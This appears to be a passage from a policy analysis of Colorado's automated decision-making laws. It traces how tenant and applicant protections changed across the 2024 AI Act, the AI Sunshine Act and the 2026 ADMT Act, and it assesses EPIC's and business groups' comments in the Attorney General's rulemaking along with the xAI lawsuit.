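### One rejected applicant under three versions

Suppose a large landlord rejects an applicant because a screening tool gave her a low score. The tool had counted the eviction of another person with the same name.

| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | AI Sunshine Act as introduced (2025) | ADMT Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice of the system and its purpose | Notice naming the vendor, product and version | Notice, which can be a prominent posting or link |
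| After the rejection | Principal reasons, the system's role, and data sources | Up to twenty characteristics that most influenced the score | The system's role; data types and sources on request |
| The wrong eviction | She can correct it | She can see and correct it | She can correct it, but not the score itself |
| Human review | If technically feasible | None | If commercially reasonable |
| Checks for bias | Landlord's yearly assessment | Vendor's analysis of legal risks | None required |
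| Vendor's liability for unlawful discrimination | Left to existing law | Shared with the landlord, each liable for the whole | In proportion to fault |

The Sunshine Act, which EPIC supported, would have given her the best chance of finding the mistake, because the eviction would probably have been among the twenty characteristics. But the landlord would not have had to reconsider after she corrected it. The ADMT Act, which EPIC criticized, offers her more on this point. She may have to ask for details before she can spot the error, but she can then request a review by a trained person with authority to reverse the decision. Both versions allow thirty days for the explanation, and by then the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else.

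If the tool also scored disabled applicants unfairly, she would be unlikely to find out under either of the later versions, whereas the 2024 Act at least required the landlord to check for this.

### The xAI lawsuit

EPIC's May statement also connected the replacement to a federal lawsuit. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act, arguing that building an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the state could not make the company redesign its systems to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on April 24, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). EPIC noted that SB 26-189 removed many of the disputed provisions, which might make some or all of the claims moot.

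The claims against the duty of care look weaker now that the duty is gone, but replacing the law did not end the case. Weiser had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause it, and StateScoop quotes their motion as saying that he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules. The court granted the pause on April 27. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that the order lets xAI seek a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, including rules for a replacement law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) still treats the suit as a possible cause of delay for the ADMT Act. No later ruling has been found, so the suit could still be unresolved when the new law is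 due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

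## What EPIC asked of the Attorney General in the 2026 rulemaking

By January 1, 2027, the Colorado Attorney General must adopt rules on what companies tell people after an adverse outcome, and on the rights to correction and human review. He may also write rules to implement and clarify the rest of the ADMT Act. On July 13, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which urged his Department of Law to use these powers to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" in the statute. The groups also asked the department to read the exemptions in the state's new Chatbot Safety Act narrowly and to limit the personal data that age checks collect.

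The department published proposed rules on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. The drafts include some of what EPIC wanted, but that doesn't show that EPIC influenced them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* explains the August rules without crediting any commenter. Business groups also got some of what they wanted. In *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, thanked the department for adopting several of its recommendations.

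### Which decisions count

EPIC accepted the Act's definitions of "automated decision-making technology" and "materially influence." It wanted a broad reading of "consequential decision," arguing that a narrow one would leave out important decisions and give companies loopholes. It suggested that the rules list examples, such as placing a child in special education, ranking employees for layoffs, deciding who may work remotely, assigning a tenant a particular apartment, and limiting how often a patient receives care.

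Most of these examples fit the statute, but EPIC's more general tests go beyond it. One would cover any use of the technology that could meaningfully affect a person's safety or well-being, including emotional and reputational well-being. The Colorado General Assembly limited the Act to seven areas, such as housing and employment, and the department can't add an eighth, even as a clarification.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had the opposite worry, told the department in July that the Act could already be read to cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity" and asked for rules to tailor its scope. EPIC's well-being test would make that worry realistic, since almost any software that sorts customers could hurt someone's reputation or feelings.

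The Colorado Department of Law did neither in its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which gave "consequential decision" only its statutory meaning. But the draft's examples of proper disclosures include a bank sending a credit card debt to collections, a landlord setting a higher security deposit and an employer passing someone over for promotion. These examples illustrate some of the law's reach, but they are not the open-ended list EPIC requested.

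In its first test case, the human "rubber stamp," EPIC argued that the law should still cover a decision when a person merely approves what the software recommends. Whether it does depends on how the rules interpret "materially influence," since an output that is only a trivial factor does not count. The department asked for comments on two ways to define a trivial factor, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護* (林, 2026).

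Under the lower standard, a factor with more than a negligible or incidental effect was not trivial, even if other factors mattered more. The department would presume material influence when the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Under the higher standard, the output could be trivial if other factors played a significantly larger role. The employer would have to show that someone with the authority and expertise to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that the result was consistent with it.

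A recruiter who approves a ranking without opening any résumés would fail either standard. The standards differ for a recruiter who sees a low score, reads the résumé and then rejects the applicant. Under the lower standard, the law would probably cover her decision because she did not record her own view before seeing the score. Under the higher standard, there is a good chance the law would not apply to her employer, even though the score may have influenced how she read the résumé.

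According to Crenshaw (2026), who commented for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the higher standard for the interim draft but kept a presumption of material influence when the decision matches the tool's output. Crenshaw supports the higher standard but objects to the presumption, arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, so companies would have less reason to pay for human review.

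This is a fair reading of the statute, which requires the output to affect the outcome. But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer has that evidence. The interim draft therefore meets EPIC's request in cases where a person merely rubber-stamps the output, but a company that documents a modest human review may still avoid the law.

Crenshaw also wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed cutoffs, because a person sets the criteria and the tool has no discretion. The August draft treated one such tool as covered, software that rejected a home buyer's application for closing-cost help because her income was above $75,000. Although a cutoff is easy to explain, the applicant still needs to know about it if the software has her income wrong.

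The second test case was ChatGPT. The Act excludes using a tool to summarize or organize information for human review, unless the tool produces a score, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. EPIC worried that companies would treat a general-purpose chatbot as exempt because it doesn't usually generate scores. EPIC agreed that summarizing an application with ChatGPT should not by itself trigger the law, but said asking ChatGPT to score the applicant should.

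EPIC is right about this exception, which depends on what the tool does in the particular case. The August draft did not say so directly. It covered companies that build a language model into a product for consequential decisions, and required them to pass the original developer's documentation on to their customers. A landlord who pastes rental applications into ChatGPT and asks for a ranking would have to work out from the statute whether the exception applies.

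### Who judges an outcome adverse

A person gets an explanation, correction and human review only after an "adverse outcome," so whoever decides whether an outcome is adverse controls access to those rights. EPIC wanted the definition to depend on what the affected person, rather than the company, perceives as adverse. It feared that companies would treat outcomes as yes or no and ignore people who got a yes on worse terms. It also argued that someone who receives an equally good alternative may have lost some self-determination to an algorithm.

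That last claim is hard to reconcile with the statute, which defines an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or that sets materially worse terms than similar people receive and is likely to limit the person's access. A person can be mistaken about whether either has happened. A company would also struggle to apply EPIC's test, because it has thirty days to send an explanation and can't know how each applicant feels. AFSA, a lenders' trade group, supported rules that give businesses clear, practical guidance in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), but a test based on perception would be unclear and impractical.

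The August draft rejected EPIC's main request by leaving the judgment to companies. Under the draft, deployers "must determine whether they need to send" a disclosure, in line with the Act and the rules. The draft did more to address EPIC's narrower concern. In one example, a student who wins a scholarship for half her tuition must receive a disclosure because she had applied for a full one. In another, a landlord must explain why he charged a tenant a $2,500 deposit when others paid as little as $1,500 for the same size of apartment.

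The deposit example also shows why EPIC distrusts companies' judgment. The tenant probably doesn't know what her neighbors paid. If the landlord wrongly decides that $2,500 is not materially worse, she gets no explanation and has little reason to suspect she was owed one. An objective test could still have addressed this, for example by requiring companies to record their reasons when their software set a higher price and they sent no disclosure.

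### How much companies must explain

EPIC wanted detailed notices both before and after a decision. The statute asks for little beforehand, since a prominent posting or link is enough. EPIC asked that even a public posting meet a long list of requirements, which the August draft met mainly on format:

| What EPIC wanted in the earlier notice | The August draft |
|---|---|
| Plain language, readable on a phone | Required |
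| Access for people with disabilities | Required, following web accessibility standards |
| The languages the company normally uses with customers | Required |
| No manipulative design | No unfair, deceptive or misleading presentation |
| Delivery before the company collects the data | Not required |
| The personal data assessed, and its weight in the decision | Main reasons, but only after an adverse outcome |
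| Details of the training data | Owed by the developer to the deployer, not to consumers |
| Whether the company did a Privacy Act assessment | Not required |

The department had more freedom over the explanations given after a decision, because the legislature had told it to clarify what they contain. EPIC urged the department to be "as prescriptive as possible." It argued that people cannot correct data they have never seen, and that someone who suspects discrimination needs to know how the software affected the decision before she can bring a claim. EPIC expected businesses to complain about the burden and replied that the legislature had already weakened the law for their benefit.

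The August draft was close to what EPIC wanted on this question. A company would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. A company that relied on a score would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one example, a tenant learns that her deposit doubled because she scored 82 out of 100 for future property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. She could also request all the specific personal data used in the decision.

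The 2024 law required principal reasons, but the ADMT Act does not mention them. The department restored them by rule and went further, providing that a company violates the Act if it cannot explain how the software influenced the decision. EPIC and its allies had asked the legislature for something similar in 2024.

Business groups objected most clearly to naming sources. The August draft required companies to identify each source of personal data by name, including the data broker that supplied a record and the court or other body where it originated. The interim draft kept this rule and presumed that a company knows where its vendors get their data. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and warned that it could lead to fraud and expose trade secrets. The Chamber preferred categories such as "public records" and argued that the statute's reference to "types, categories,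 and sources" would make little sense if companies had to name every source.

That textual argument is weak, because "categories" most naturally refers to categories of data, not of sources. Naming the sources is also more useful. A tenant whose file contains someone else's eviction can correct it with one landlord, but unless she knows which broker supplied the record, the next landlord may buy it too. The Chamber's argument about vendors is stronger. The statute requires these details only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer," which is hard to reconcile with presuming that the deployer has it.

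Crenshaw also opposed disclosing scores themselves, arguing that a competitor or fraudster might use them to work out how a model operates. One applicant's score reveals little about a model, although thousands of scores might reveal more. The Chamber instead proposed telling people only the categories of data behind a score, which would leave the tenant in the example unaware that she had scored 82.

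EPIC also asked the department not to relax requirements for particular industries. The August draft appears to have relaxed them for companies that already send notices under federal credit laws. The statute accepts a lender's federal notice only if it meets Colorado's own requirements, but the draft required only that the notice include instructions for getting more information and an explanation of the person's rights. The notice could therefore omit the plain-language account of what the software did. The draft treated employers the same way. In one example, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the other 77 get the federal notice with these additions.

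### Risk assessments before deployment

The July comments asked the department to "clarify" that companies should assess a system's risks before using it. EPIC argued that an assessment can prevent harm, whereas notices and appeals begin once the company is already using the system on people. It cited the Colorado Privacy Act, which requires companies to do data protection assessments that the department can demand to see, and California's rules, which require risk assessments for automated technology in significant decisions.

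The policy argument is good, but the legal argument is weak. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the legislature dropped the assessment requirement, so the ADMT Act contains none for the department to clarify. The department says its discretionary power covers the entire part of the code that contains the Act, and it can also write rules needed to administer the wider Consumer Protection Act. Both powers are broad, but a court would probably ask which provision a new assessment duty was implementing.

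The Privacy Act doesn't fill the gap. Its own terms determine when its assessments apply, regardless of the new rules, and it generally does not treat employees and job applicants as consumers. The legislature lifted that limit in the ADMT Act for the right to correct personal data, but not for assessments. The California comparison has a similar problem. Zweifel-Keegan describes that state's rules as giving substance to "essentially a placeholder" in its privacy law, whereas Colorado's legislature had removed the requirement altogether.

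The August draft did not include risk assessments, and no account of the interim draft mentions them. The Chamber's general complaint that several rules go beyond the statutory text would have been strongest against a rule requiring them.

The department could take the more modest step of requiring developers to disclose how they tested a tool and what they found. The Act requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks, and 林 reports that the department asked whether the rules should require this disclosure. A landlord could then read about the testing before buying screening software. But the Act wouldn't require developers to test for bias, so a developer that had never done so would have no results to disclose.

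### How often a company can cure a violation

EPIC wanted the rules to make clear that companies will seldom be able to use the Act's sixty-day right to cure. If a company uses software to deny someone a job, an apartment or a mortgage, the job or home will probably go to someone else before the sixty days end.

This argument is persuasive about the harm but slightly misdescribes the violation. The Act allows a company to reject an applicant because of a bad score, as long as it provides the required notice, explanation, correction and review. A company can cure some failures to do so, such as a broken link or a missing version number, without leaving anyone much worse off. But sending a missing explanation two months late may technically cure the violation even though the applicant can no longer get the apartment by appealing. The department could have drawn this distinction by rule, since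 the statute lets the Attorney General decide when a cure is possible, but the August draft did not address it.

The draft offered some help in another way by requiring a company, where possible, to put an adverse outcome on hold while it corrected the person's data or conducted a human review. The company would also have to presume that human review is commercially reasonable when the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the interim draft's standards for human review still went beyond this. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output.

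EPIC also asked for an end date to the right to cure. It compared the right to the Privacy Act's version, which expired in 2025, and warned against giving companies an "unlimited" way out. But the right already ends in 2030, as the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law confirms. EPIC could reasonably have objected that three years is too long, but only the legislature can shorten a period set by statute.

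The Chamber wanted the rules to move in the opposite direction. Companies have no right to cure "knowing" or "repeated" violations, and Crenshaw proposed defining these as systemic or uncorrected violations so that a company could still cure an isolated error. That is sensible for clerical mistakes, but "knowing" ordinarily describes what a company knew, and a company can knowingly withhold an explanation from a single applicant.

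### The October hearing

The hearing on October 26 drew complaints from both sides. EPIC called the proposed rules "a positive step," and it filed new comments with its two partners on provisions that companies could use to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, now EPIC's counsel, testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility." At least two provisions in the drafts support her concern. Companies decide for themselves whether an outcome is adverse, and they can exempt a decision from the law by documenting enough human review.

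Businesses were more worried about time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups objected to the tight schedule and to possible conflicts with existing laws. The interim draft kept January 1, 2027, as its effective date. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the department publishes final rules, or else a grace period or staggered deadlines. The department had said only, in its cover letter, that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement is not binding and that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs.

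The request has merit, since a company can't build a disclosure system around rules it receives in December. But the department could postpone only its own rules. The statute's duties would still begin on January 1, and the statute would still lack the assessments EPIC wanted. The Chamber seems to have recognized this limit, because it asked the department to say on the record if it lacked the power to grant an extension.

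As long as the Attorney General keeps the cover letter's promise, many of the failures that concern EPIC may have no consequences, even where the rules clearly prohibit them. For example, a landlord who carelessly fails to explain a rejection has probably not committed an egregious and intentional violation, and the applicant cannot sue under the Act.

No final rules have been found as of December 5, 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline for adopting them.
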